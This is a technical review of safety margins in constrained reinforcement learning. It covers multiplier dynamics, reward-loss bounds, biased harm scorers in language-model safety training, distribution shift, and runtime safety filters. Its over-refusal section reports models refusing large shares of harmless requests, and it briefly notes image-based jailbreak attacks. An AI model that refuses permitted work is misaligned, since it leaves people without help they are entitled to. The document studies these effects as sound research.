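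A fixed schedule can't react if the policy becomes unsafe, so two automatic versions adjust the limit during training. PI Simmer raises the limit when the measured cost is below a reference level and lowers it when the cost is above. The size of the change depends on the current error and the sum of recent errors. Q Simmer learns by trial and error when to move to a looser or stricter limit. On a task where the policy swings up a pendulum, both versions reduced the number of unsafe episodes, though an initial burst of them remained.

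Simmer also gives the policy the remaining cost allowance for the current episode as an input. This can be essential when two safe routes cross, because a robot that switches from one to the other could exceed its allowance if its policy doesn't account for how much it has already used.

On Safety Gym, with five seeds, Simmer earned about the same reward as the same algorithm with a fixed limit, and generally had lower safety costs during training. However, the two differed in both the schedule and the information given to the policy. In a pendulum experiment with a limit on mean cost, adding the information without the schedule left almost no violations, so the schedule may explain only part of Simmer's advantage. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Simmer needs more training data, because it effectively learns a series of policies.

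A margin that shrinks to zero makes sense only if the error it covers also shrinks to zero. More data reduces estimation error, but finished networks from different seeds may still differ. Simmer ends with a training limit of d, which leaves no margin for those differences. A team that wants protection both during training and afterwards could use the same schedule but end with a training limit of d − m.

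### The most that a margin can cost

The ceiling on the price follows from mixing two policies. Suppose the best policy at the deployment limit has cost d and reward R*, and a safer policy has cost d − s and reward R⁰. At the start of each episode, we run the safer policy with probability m/s and the best policy otherwise. The expected cost is

(1 − m/s) × d + (m/s) × (d − s) = d − m

so the mixture exactly meets the training limit. Its expected reward is

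R* − (m/s) × (R* − R⁰)

The best policy under the tighter limit earns at least as much reward as this mixture, so the margin reduces reward by at most m/s of the gap between the two policies' rewards. Bai and colleagues prove a bound of this form, and Zuo and colleagues derive theirs from the same mixture.

If the limit is 25 and the safer policy has a cost of 5, then s is 20. A margin of 5 loses at most 5/20, or 25%, of the reward gap. If the rewards are 100 and 60, the gap is 40 and the loss is at most 10.

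The five pilot runs in the earlier example, all with the same limit, justified margins of 4.8, 6.8 or 12.3 depending on the guarantee. With a safer policy at a cost of 5, these margins would lose at most 24%, 34% and 61.5% of the gap. If the spread stayed the same, training ten pilots instead of five would reduce the largest margin to 8.5 and its maximum loss to 42.5%. The reward saved can therefore justify training more pilots.

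The safest policy doesn't always give the most useful ceiling on lost reward. A chatbot that refuses every request may be extremely safe, but its reward is far below the best policy's. Suppose the team also has a policy with a cost of 15 and a reward of 92. Mixing it half and half with the best policy also gives a cost of 20, but loses 4 in reward instead of 10. A team can find the lowest ceiling by doing this calculation for every safer policy it has.

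### The multiplier as a price

Once training has settled, lowering the limit by a very small margin reduces the reward by about λ times that margin, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For example, if λ is 0.6, lowering the limit by 0.1 reduces the reward by about 0.06.

The best achievable reward is a concave function of the tightening, a fact used in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each further unit of tightening therefore lowers that reward by at least as much as the unit before, so the total loss from a margin m is at least λ × m. In the example, a λ of 0.6 and a margin of 5 give a loss of at least 3, and the mixing argument gives a loss of at most 4, so the team would know the loss quite precisely before training any model at the tighter limit.

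Ding and colleagues also prove that λ is at most (R* − R⁰)/s. Tightening the limit by m reduces the distance to the safer policy to s − m, so the ceiling on λ rises. This table uses only the safer policy with a cost of 5 and a reward of 60:

| Margin | Training limit | Largest possible loss of reward | Largest possible λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 4.0 |
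| 15 | 10 | 30 | 8.0 |
| 19 | 6 | 38 | 40.0 |

The loss grows steadily, but the multiplier can become very large when little slack is left, as it did in the LARA sweep. Bai and colleagues require the margin to be at most half the slack, so the ceiling on λ at most doubles. Zuo and colleagues impose the same condition on the later episodes in their proof.

### Margins that no policy can meet

If the margin is larger than the slack, even the safest policy exceeds the training limit. Suppose the safest policy has a cost of 5 and the team uses a margin of 22, which lowers the limit from 25 to 3. Apart from sampling noise, measured cost then always exceeds the training limit by at least 2. With a step size of 0.02, λ never converges, because it rises by at least 0.04 at every update, or at least 40 over 1,000 updates.

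Reward eventually has almost no influence on training. The finished model may still be well within the deployment limit of 25, because the algorithm has pushed its cost towards 5. But it will probably be far less useful than it could have been. If the multiplier keeps rising after cost has stopped falling, the margin is probably too large.

A team can estimate the slack in advance by training one model to minimise cost and ignore reward. If that model reaches a cost of 5, the slack is at least 20, and possibly more, since training may not have found the safest policy. This check also matters for a schedule like Simmer's, which depends on the task being solvable at every limit it uses.

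### Measured losses of reward

In experiments with FlexDOME, larger margins reduced strong violation but increased the loss of reward, and very large margins were much too conservative.

In this environment, the safety score at each step is 1 minus the reward, so every extra point of safety lowers the reward by exactly one point, and the mixing bound is exact. The required score is at most 2.5 out of 5, so the best allowed reward is at least 2.5, and the final margin of about 0.05 lowers it by roughly 2% or less. The researchers designed the two goals to conflict completely, so a margin of the same size could well lower the reward less in a task where the goals overlap.

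In other experiments, the loss of reward was too small to notice. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) compared a margin of 0.5 with no margin on a random problem with ten states. The margin removed the violation, and reward converged slightly faster. The slack in this problem can't exceed 1.45, so the margin used more than a third of it. The mixing bound would have allowed a loss of more than a third of the reward gap, so the bound can be much larger than the actual loss.

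These results and the yield losses from the chemical-process backoffs suggest that the performance lost to a tighter limit depends much more on the task than on the size of the margin. But they come from small or simulated problems, so they are a poor guide to how much helpfulness a large language model would lose.

### Why the proofs don't carry over to large networks

The mixing argument assumes that training can find any policy, including one that behaves like the mixture. A neural network with a fixed design may not be able to represent it. The 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues therefore adds a term for representation error to the loss from the margin:

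representation error / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can be at most 100, and an error of 0.001 adds 10 to the possible loss. The margin also has to cover an approximation error that is hard to measure for a large network and that more training may not remove.

A developer could avoid the representation problem by storing both models and choosing between them at random for each conversation. The mixing bound would then apply to the whole system. But some users would get the less safe model, so this makes sense only if the limit is meant to apply to the average over conversations.

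Other assumptions fail as well:

- The proof for general policies requires every change to the parameters to alter the policy's behaviour. Large networks usually have many redundant parameters that break this condition.
- The resulting "zero violation" is an average over training iterations, so it permits an unsafe final checkpoint.
- FlexDOME and the algorithm of Li and colleagues estimate the environment from repeated visits to a finite set of states. A language model's state includes all the text so far, and most long texts never occur twice.
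- Ding and colleagues extend their last-policy result to approximate policies, but the approximation errors must be of order ε⁸. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 would require errors of about 0.00000001.

For large networks, the mixing bound is best treated as a rough planning estimate. A team that follows the earlier procedure for choosing a margin will already have pilot runs at both the original and the tightened limit. Comparing their average rewards measures directly how much reward is lost by tightening the limit, with no assumption about what the network can represent. Rewards vary between seeds, so five runs at each limit will reveal a large loss but could easily miss a small one.

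## Which failures does a margin leave uncovered?

A margin sized from past runs covers how much results vary from run to run. It does not cover an error that shifts every run in the same direction, because that error does not show up in the differences between runs. A margin can cover a systematic error only if the developer has measured that error some other way.

In the earlier example with five pilot runs, a margin of 4.8 lowered the training limit from 25 to 20.2. Suppose the limit applies to the number of accidents, and the software misses one accident in five. Runs with a recorded average of 20.2 accidents then actually average 25.25. This undercount is larger than the margin, so about half the runs again exceed the limit of 25.

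### A biased scorer moves the limit

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes how this happens in language-model training. Han took a small model that answers questions about images and trained it to decline harmful requests. A second model, the scorer, estimated the probability that each answer helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Training had two limits, which Han calls budgets: at most 10% harmful answers to harmful prompts, and at most 10% refusals of harmless ones. Each budget had its own multiplier.

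A multiplier responds to what the scorer reports, which may differ from the truth. Write h for the true rate, ε for the budget and b for the scorer's bias, so that the scorer reports h + b. The multiplier settles when the reported rate equals the budget, h + b = ε, which gives

h = ε − b

Bias in the scorer acts like an unintended margin. With a budget of 10%, a scorer that overestimates the rate by 3 points holds the true rate at 7%, and one that underestimates it by 3 points lets the true rate reach 13%. If the reported rate stays below the budget, λ falls to 0 and the constraint switches off. If it stays above the budget whatever the model does, λ climbs to its cap, which Han set at 10.

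The refusal budget had the second problem. On a labelled sample of answers to harmless prompts, the scorer's mean refusal probability was 18%, but the true rate was 2%. With b = +0.16, the multiplier was pushing the true refusal rate towards 0.10 − 0.16 = −6%, which is impossible. The step size was 0.5, so each update added about 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04 to λ. Over 80 training steps that adds up to 3.2, and λ actually reached 2.8. By then the model was refusing only 2% of harmless queries, but training still penalised refusals heavily, which worked against the harm budget.

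A margin would make this worse, since a refusal budget of 5% would aim for −11%.

To correct the biases, Han had a stronger model label some of the training answers, then fitted a map from the scorer's probabilities to the labelled rates. The penalty and the multiplier use the mapped scores, but the basic reward uses the raw ones, because the map gives many different answers the same value and training depends on the differences between their scores. The map reduced both biases to about 0.01.

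The table gives means over three seeds. GRPO, the underlying algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Harm is the share of harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Training method | Held-out harm | Harmless queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
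| Budgets, calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Calibration gave the lowest harm in every seed. The same judge model supplied the labels for both the map and the final evaluation, which could make the result look better than it is. But in another version of the method, a map fitted to a different model's labels did about as well (6.6% harm against 6.1%), and the judge agreed well with a human annotator on 200 answers.

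### Correcting a known bias with the limit

A developer who knows the bias can build it into the training limit. To hold the true rate at d − m, the formula requires

training limit = d − m + b

For refusals this gives 26% before any margin, which is looser than the deployment limit. Han tried a 26% refusal budget in one seed, using a simpler version of the method. Held-out harm was 12.7% with the uncorrected budget, 9.5% with the 26% budget, and 7.1% with calibration.

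The shifted budget fell short partly because the bias on harm changed during training. It averaged only −0.02 over the whole run but was −0.24 early on, when there was most harm, so the scorer missed a great deal of it. The refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout. A fixed correction suits a stable bias like that one, but if the bias changes with the model, the correction needs a map fitted to answers from all stages of training.

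Ordinary tests can miss a scorer's bias because they usually measure how well it ranks answers. Han cubed the probabilities from another scorer, Jev, before using them in the penalty and the multiplier. Cubing turns 0.5 into 0.125 but preserves the order of the answers. The harm multiplier fell back to 0 in all three seeds, and held-out harm was 12.2%, no better than without a budget. On the labelled training answers, the cubed scores averaged 5%, while the true rate was about 19%. Offsetting that bias would require a margin of about 14 points, which is more than the entire 10% budget.

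Learned cost estimates can also be too low in robot control. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this as a key cause of violations during training. Its method records unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them.

### When a stricter limit never reaches the model

Standard GRPO can cancel the multiplier λ. If p is the scorer's probability of harm, the penalised reward for an answer to a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)p. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to 1 + λ, so the division removes that factor.

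With this version of GRPO and calibrated scores, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but held-out harm was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget. Tightening the limit would only have raised λ further. The successful runs either standardised the reward and the penalty separately before applying λ or skipped the division. If the multiplier keeps rising while measured cost stays flat, that is a reason to check the code before changing the margin.

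### Why a 10% budget does not mean 10% harm

Han also varied the harm budget, using Jev as the scorer and one seed per setting:

| Harm budget | Scorer's estimate at the end of training | λ at the end | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0 | 12.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 0 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 9% | 3.78 | 6.5% |

Tighter budgets reduced harm, but not proportionally. The 20% budget had almost no effect because the model soon met it and λ returned to 0. Tightening the budget from 10% to 5% lowered harm by only 1.1 points, partly because λ was still rising when training stopped.

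Held-out harm was also below the training estimate in every row. The training prompts were unusually hard because Han started with 598 harmful prompts and kept only those on which the original model gave both harmful and harmless answers in four tries. The original model's harm rate on those tries was therefore between 25% and 75% for every training prompt, compared with 17.1% over the held-out set. Even standard GRPO, which has no budget, kept held-out harm under 10%.

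A team that must keep harm below 8% on prompts like the held-out ones might therefore manage with a training budget of 10%, a negative margin. But the seed affects harm more than the last step of tightening does. With a 10% budget, three seeds gave held-out harm of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, so one of the three would have failed. Because the nominal budget is a poor guide to the resulting harm, the practical approach is to train several seeds at each of a few budgets, measure harm on prompts that represent deployment, and choose from the results.

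### The safety paradox

A stricter limit can leave an algorithm with too few violations to learn from. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so its estimates of danger can get worse, and this makes the policy less safe.

Their measure of danger in a state is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. It is close to 1 just before a violation and close to 0 far away from one. They prove two results:

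- The upper bound on the relative error of this estimate grows as violations become more distant and their timing becomes more variable.
- Under certain assumptions, making a policy safer makes the timing at least as variable as before.

Together, these results mean that the error bound grows as the policy improves, although the actual error could be smaller than the bound. The second result also applies only to states where each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the policy closer to a violation, so it is weak evidence about policies that are already very safe.

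A random walk shows the effect. Suppose a violation lies ten steps to the right. A walker who moves right 90% of the time gets there in 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A safer walker, who moves right only 60% of the time, takes 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 35. With γ = 0.97, the value in the paper's experiments, the typical relative error of an estimate based on one walk rises from 8% to 61%. (The paper's own formula makes the variance ten times too large in this example, because it multiplies the time for one step to the right by ten instead of adding ten independent times. The conclusion is the same.)

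The proposed remedy is a second policy that tries to cause violations while staying close to the main policy. It switches on when more than 95% of recent states look safe, and then collects half the data. The algorithm reweights this data to reflect what the main policy would encounter. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robot tasks with five seeds. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task, and safety cost still spiked late in training. Adding it cut unsafe steps per episode on one navigation task from 0.61 to 0.09 and lowered reward by about 3%. On some other tasks, the improvement was small compared with the variation between seeds.

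The second policy has to crash on purpose, so this works only in a simulator. The experiments all used a limit of zero and did not test margins, but a margin also reduces violations and could well have the same side effect. GRPO has a similar weakness. If all the answers to a harmful prompt are equally safe, none scores above the group's average and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is why Han chose prompts with mixed results.

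### Low cost from doing nothing

A policy can also meet a safety limit by making little progress on its task. In the racing experiments described earlier, Tetteh and Fleming ran 950 test episodes with 19 trained cars, and no car completed any of the seven stages of the route. Cars trained without a safety limit travelled 5.7 units of distance on average and had a mean cost of 342. Those trained with PPO-Lagrangian and the CLIP reward travelled 2.3 units on average and had a mean cost of 16.

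Across six methods, mean cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, mostly because two methods drove much further than the rest. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so inactivity doesn't explain all the differences in cost.

The same problem casts some doubt on the study's main positive result, the drop in catastrophes in heavy traffic, because some of that drop may have come from cars that barely drove. With the CLIP reward, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

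Tightening the limit did not make the racing cars comply. In one configuration, training limits of 35, 25 and 15 gave mean costs of 46.5, 43.8 and 42.5 over the last ten epochs. Lowering the limit by 20 points therefore reduced cost by only 4, though the strictest and loosest limits had only one seed each. A developer who sees this should look for a fault in the training method or the task. Reporting progress alongside cost, or requiring a minimum amount of progress, would at least expose a policy that is safe only because the car stands still.

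### Over-refusal

Refusing is a chatbot's equivalent of standing still. Han instructed the original model to decline harmful requests, without training it. Held-out harm fell to 5.0%, about the same as with calibrated budgets, but the model refused 25% of harmless queries, compared with 4% under those budgets. A limit on harm alone would not reveal this difference.

Commercial models differ widely on this. In May 2026, for *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models matched requests about protein design, which were worded similarly but changed the target from an ordinary human protein to, for example, a bacterial toxin.

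| Model | Harmless requests refused | Highest-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

A 5% limit on the share of highest-risk requests that a model does not refuse would accept Kimi and reject Grok, although Grok is far better at telling these requests from harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although 4.6 already refused every highest-risk request. These figures cover each company's whole service, including any separate filters, so they don't show that training caused the increase. The highest-risk requests had a plausible research purpose, so refusing all of them is not obviously right.

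Training can cause over-refusal, though. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety training that raised the share of attacks two models resisted above 90%, but also pushed refusals of harmless prompts that looked toxic past 20%. The paper's explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it represents in a similar way. The added pressure from a tighter harm limit would probably spread refusals further.

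Better data or a more capable model can improve the trade-off itself. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless training prompts that differ from the ones the model wrongly refuses. It proposes extracting the harmless parts of harmful prompts and building new harmless examples around them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on harmless, borderline and harmful tasks together. When the developers enlarged the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data fixed, over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

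### New users and new environments

A margin based on variation between random seeds can be far too small when the users change. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy trained on one patient and then treated nine others. The safety target was to keep a risk index, which combines the dangers of low and high blood sugar, below 5.

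Seven of the eight algorithms met the target on the training patients but missed it on new ones. The eighth did badly on both groups. FOCOPS's index averaged 3.50 in training with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a margin based on that spread would have been tiny. On new patients its index rose by 2.77, about 20 times the standard deviation. CUP, which had the lowest index in training, was 1.73 below the target there but 0.88 above it on new patients.

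A margin can cover a change in conditions if something bounds its effect. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple bound:

violation probability after the change ≤ α + L × δ

Here α is the violation probability before the change, δ is the size of the change, and L measures how sensitive safety is to that change. If the deployment limit is 5% and L × δ is 3%, training to a 2% limit is enough. This might work for a robot whose load varies within a known range. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance between patients with unknown metabolisms, or between ordinary prompts and an attack.

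Small errors also add up over a long episode. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the error in predicted cost per step, multiplied by the number of steps, to stay below the margin. If the margin is 5 and the episode has 1,000 steps, the average error per step must be below 0.005, and one very unfamiliar state can break that condition.

Kwon and colleagues got better results by applying a margin while the policy was in use. Their shield predicts each patient's blood sugar for the next two hours and discourages actions that would take it below 80 mg/dL, although the clinical limit is 70. If the prediction is at most 10 too high, an action that passes the check keeps the patient above 70. The prediction model adapts to each patient's data, so the margin only has to cover the remaining error. In type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield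 raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in the healthy range by 14 points to 93%. It doesn't guarantee that patients stay above 70, however, because it makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out, and its predictive check switches off when blood sugar is already between 60 and 80.

### Attackers

Adversarial prompts are harder to cover than new patients because attackers look for whatever the training missed. Han tested the models on HADES, a collection of attacks that hide the intent in specially optimised images and were not used in training. The calibrated model gave harmful answers to 12.8% of them, which exceeded its 10% budget but was much better than the 28.9% with standard GRPO. The safety training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, even though the model missed its budget. HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same weakness, since it depends on deployment prompts resembling the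 test prompts.

A wider margin is a reasonable precaution against mild variations on known attacks. But the team needs examples of a new kind of attack to measure the harm rate and to train against it.

### Extra margin, new labels or new data?

Labelling a sample of current answers is the simplest way to find out which remedy is needed. If the scorer's average matches the labels and the only problem is variation between runs, a margin is enough. If the scorer is off by a steady amount, the team can shift the limit or recalibrate the scorer. If the error changes as the model changes, the team has to recalibrate the scorer on new answers. If the scorer is accurate but the model fails with a particular group of users or prompts, the team needs to train on data from that group.

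Calibration takes fairly few labels. Han used only 200 per question to bring the bias down to about 0.01. But a sample that small leaves some uncertainty. If the true rate is 10%, the rate measured from 200 labels has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. A margin can cover this error because the size of the error is known. A margin of 1.645 × 2.1, or about 3.5 points, gives 95% confidence, and 2,000 labels would reduce the margin needed to 1.1 points.

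## When is a tighter limit the right remedy?

A tighter limit is the right remedy when finished models land on both sides of the deployment limit by chance, the cost measure is accurate, and losing some performance to the tighter limit is preferable to another training run. If any of these conditions fails, another remedy is usually better, though most alternatives can also be combined with a tighter limit.

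| Remedy | Violation it addresses | What it gives up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter training limit | Finished models that land above the limit by chance | Some reward in every model | Proofs for small problems, simulations, few tests across many runs |
| Steadier training | Swings in cost within a run | Time spent tuning extra settings | Simulated robots, four to six seeds |
| Retraining and selection | A finished model that fails its test | Extra training runs | Statistical guarantee from the test |
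| Tail or per-prompt limit | Bad episodes or answers behind a good average | Some reward, and less precise estimates | Simulated robots, a few language models |
| Filter or override in use | Unsafe actions by any policy | Computation at every step, and sometimes useful actions | Proofs when the model of danger is exact, simulations |

### Steadier training

The ordinary multiplier, λ, lags behind the cost. It peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, so the cost drops well below the limit before λ comes down.

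Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering and borrowed the standard cure. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the kind that can hold an oven at a set temperature, also responds to the current error and to its trend:

λ = max(0, K_P × error + K_I × sum + K_D × rise)

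The error is the current cost minus the limit, and the sum is the running total of past errors, kept from going below 0. The rise is the increase in cost since the last update, or 0 if cost fell. The developer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at 0, the result is essentially the ordinary multiplier.

Suppose the limit is 10, K_I is 0.02 and the sum is 25, so the ordinary λ is 0.50. If cost then jumps from 12 to 16, the sum rises to 31 and the ordinary λ rises to only 0.62. With K_P and K_D both at 0.05, the proportional and derivative terms add 0.30 and 0.20, so λ rises to 1.12 instead. If cost then falls to 9, λ drops to 0.55.

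On four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term damped the swings and reduced total excess cost during training across a wide range of K_I values. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the reward.

Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. In *LOCU* (2026), which handles several constraints at once, only a narrow range of gains kept cost steady near its limits. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that gains tuned for one task rarely suit another.

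Their replacement estimates the disturbances that make cost fluctuate and corrects for them. It also follows a temporary limit that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly to d. Their best reported result is 74% fewer violations. The temporary limit moves in the opposite direction to Simmer's. Because it permits violations early in training, it suits a simulator better than a real robot.

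### A correction that depends on sensitivity

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, strengthens the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit. It replaces λ in the policy update with

λ + f × excess / G²

where the excess is the amount by which cost is over the limit and G is the length of the cost gradient, which measures how sharply cost responds to a change in the network's parameters. The setting f is the share of the excess that the correction tries to remove.

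If the excess is 6 and f is 0.3, the extra weight is 0.45 when G is 2 but only 0.05 when G is 6. Both weights are meant to reduce cost by about 1.8. A fixed penalty would reduce cost too little where cost responds slowly and too much where it responds sharply.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with other methods on nine simulated tasks, with five seeds and a limit of 25. The table gives the average number of epochs above the limit. Training lasted 500 epochs, but the paper's violation frequency leaves out the first 30%, so these counts are probably out of 350.

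| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 112 | 144 | 66 |
| PointButton | 83 | 125 | 104 |
| CarGoal | 141 | 148 | 117 |
| CarButton | 214 | 108 | 116 |
| Ant | 122 | 135 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 140 | 124 | 101 |
| HalfCheetah | 110 | 118 | 40 |
| Hopper | 83 | 114 | 13 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 116 | 20 |

CSPO spent fewer epochs above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, and it returned to safety faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and the PID multiplier on all nine. The PID multiplier's violations were shorter but more frequent than PPO-Lagrangian's. It recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks but also spent more epochs above the limit on seven.

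CSPO's average cost over the last 100 epochs was within the limit on every task. On PointButton it was 24.4, with a 95% interval of ±0.3, compared with ±4.7 for PPO-Lagrangian. But about 30% of CSPO's epochs on that task were above the limit, if the count of those epochs is out of 350, so a developer who deploys the last checkpoint could easily get an unsafe one.

The method also needs a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when unsafe events are rare. The best f depends on the task. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

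### A penalty with a built-in margin

PID control and CSPO leave the target at d, so they can shrink the typical excess without making more runs comply. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, also move the target. They add a barrier, a penalty that grows as cost approaches the limit from below. Its effective weight on cost is

1 / (τ × distance below the limit)

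up to a maximum of τ, a setting that the developer chooses. Training settles where this weight equals the price λ at which the policy trades reward for cost. With τ = 1 and a price of 0.6, the policy stops about 1.7 below the limit, and doubling τ halves that distance. The barrier therefore creates a margin, but the developer controls its size only indirectly.

The experiments used six seeds. The table gives mean costs with the half-width of the 95% interval. TRPO-Lagrangian combines an ordinary multiplier with TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO.

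| Task | Limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 |

The new method's means are 3% to 6% below the limit, with far less scatter and higher reward on every task. The barrier may not be the only cause, because the method also rewards exploration near the limit.

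Individual runs could still exceed the limit. On HalfCheetah, an interval of ±16 over six seeds implies a standard deviation of about 20 between runs. The mean cost is 18 below the limit, so nearly a fifth of runs would exceed it if costs are normally distributed.

Steadier training is most useful when combined with a margin, because the required margin is proportional to the spread between runs. In the earlier example with five pilot runs, halving the standard deviation from 2.92 to 1.46 would cut the 95% prediction margin from 6.8 to 3.4. The upper bound on lost reward would then fall from 34% to 17% of the reward gap between the best policy and the safest one.

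### Retraining until a model complies

A team can also leave the limit alone, test each finished model and retrain if it fails. If a share p of runs comply, the team needs 1/p runs on average to get a compliant model. The table assumes that final costs follow a bell curve centred on the training limit and that the test is always correct.

| Margin, in standard deviations between runs | Runs that comply | Average runs per compliant model |
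|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.45 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.19 |
| 1.645 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.02 |

A margin of one standard deviation saves 0.81 runs on average. Most of that comes from the first half of the margin, and doubling the margin to two standard deviations saves only another 0.17 runs.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much performance is lost. In the earlier example, each unit of margin lowered reward by 0.6 to 0.8 points from a starting value of 100. A margin of one standard deviation, or 2.92 units, would therefore lower reward by about 1.8 to 2.3 points.

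This slightly overstates the difference, because selecting compliant runs also tends to pick cautious models. Compliant runs average 0.80 standard deviations below the limit without a margin, and 1.29 below it with a margin of one standard deviation. If lower cost goes with lower reward across runs, as it does when the limit changes, the real difference in reward is only about one point.

The team would do the extra run once, but the lower reward would last as long as the model is in use. Retraining is clearly better for a small policy that trains overnight, but even a 16% chance of failure may be too high for a model that takes months and a large share of a company's computers to train.

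Retraining also works when runs either succeed or fail completely, a case where a slightly tighter limit would do little. If three runs in ten are safe, as the lane-keeping results suggested for SAC-Lagrangian, the team needs 3.3 runs on average to get a safe one. But the team has to test the runs accurately and correct for repeated attempts.

### Limits on episodes or answers

If the requirement applies to individual episodes or answers, lowering the mean addresses it only indirectly. *Saute RL* compares methods on tasks that include a simulated car that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Like Simmer, Sauté gives the policy its remaining safety allowance as an input, and it aims to keep every episode within that allowance. The tail-constrained method limits the average over the worst episodes.

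| Method | Mean cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Tail-constrained | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

With the PID multiplier, the mean episode cost is 13.72, but one episode in a hundred has a cost above 83. No realistic margin on the mean would directly address those episodes. Both alternatives nearly eliminated high-cost episodes, and the loss of reward was small compared with the reward's spread of about 0.5.

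For language models, the nearest equivalent is RePO's rectified cost, which stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. An even finer limit applies to each state separately, and a neural network learns a multiplier for each. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a network makes the swings worse, partly because it can penalise safe states near dangerous ones. The paper proposes a more stable version.

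Runs can still differ after a team changes the constraint. Canary limits the probability of a bad episode, but 8 of its 90 runs broke the limit. A team may therefore need a margin on the new constraint too.

### Enforcement while the model runs

A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out. If the filter predicts danger, it changes the action or switches to a simpler backup controller. A good filter makes the whole system's safety depend much less on how a particular training run turned out.

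In the method of Yun and colleagues, which kept every test episode safe, the filter simulates a backup policy from the current state. The backup policy steers the vehicle to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The filter then makes the smallest change to the main policy's proposed action that still lets the backup policy reach this region. The proof holds for any main policy, however badly trained, so an unlucky seed can make the vehicle perform poorly but can't make it leave the safe region.

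The main policy is not safe by itself. Removing the filter from the trained drone cut the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0%. Adding the filter only after training also made 100% of episodes safe, but the drone followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately than one trained with the filter.

These guarantees depend on a correct model of danger. Yun and colleagues assume the vehicle's equations of motion are known and deterministic. Haroon and colleagues use a simpler override, whose proof relies on an approximation near a balance point. When they changed the mass of their simulated systems by up to 30%, all episodes still ended safely, though at 0.7 times the normal mass the cart-and-pole controller needed an override at 14% of its decisions. The proof doesn't hold for their more complex drone. A Lagrangian method also had no hard violations on that drone, so an override isn't always safer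 in practice.

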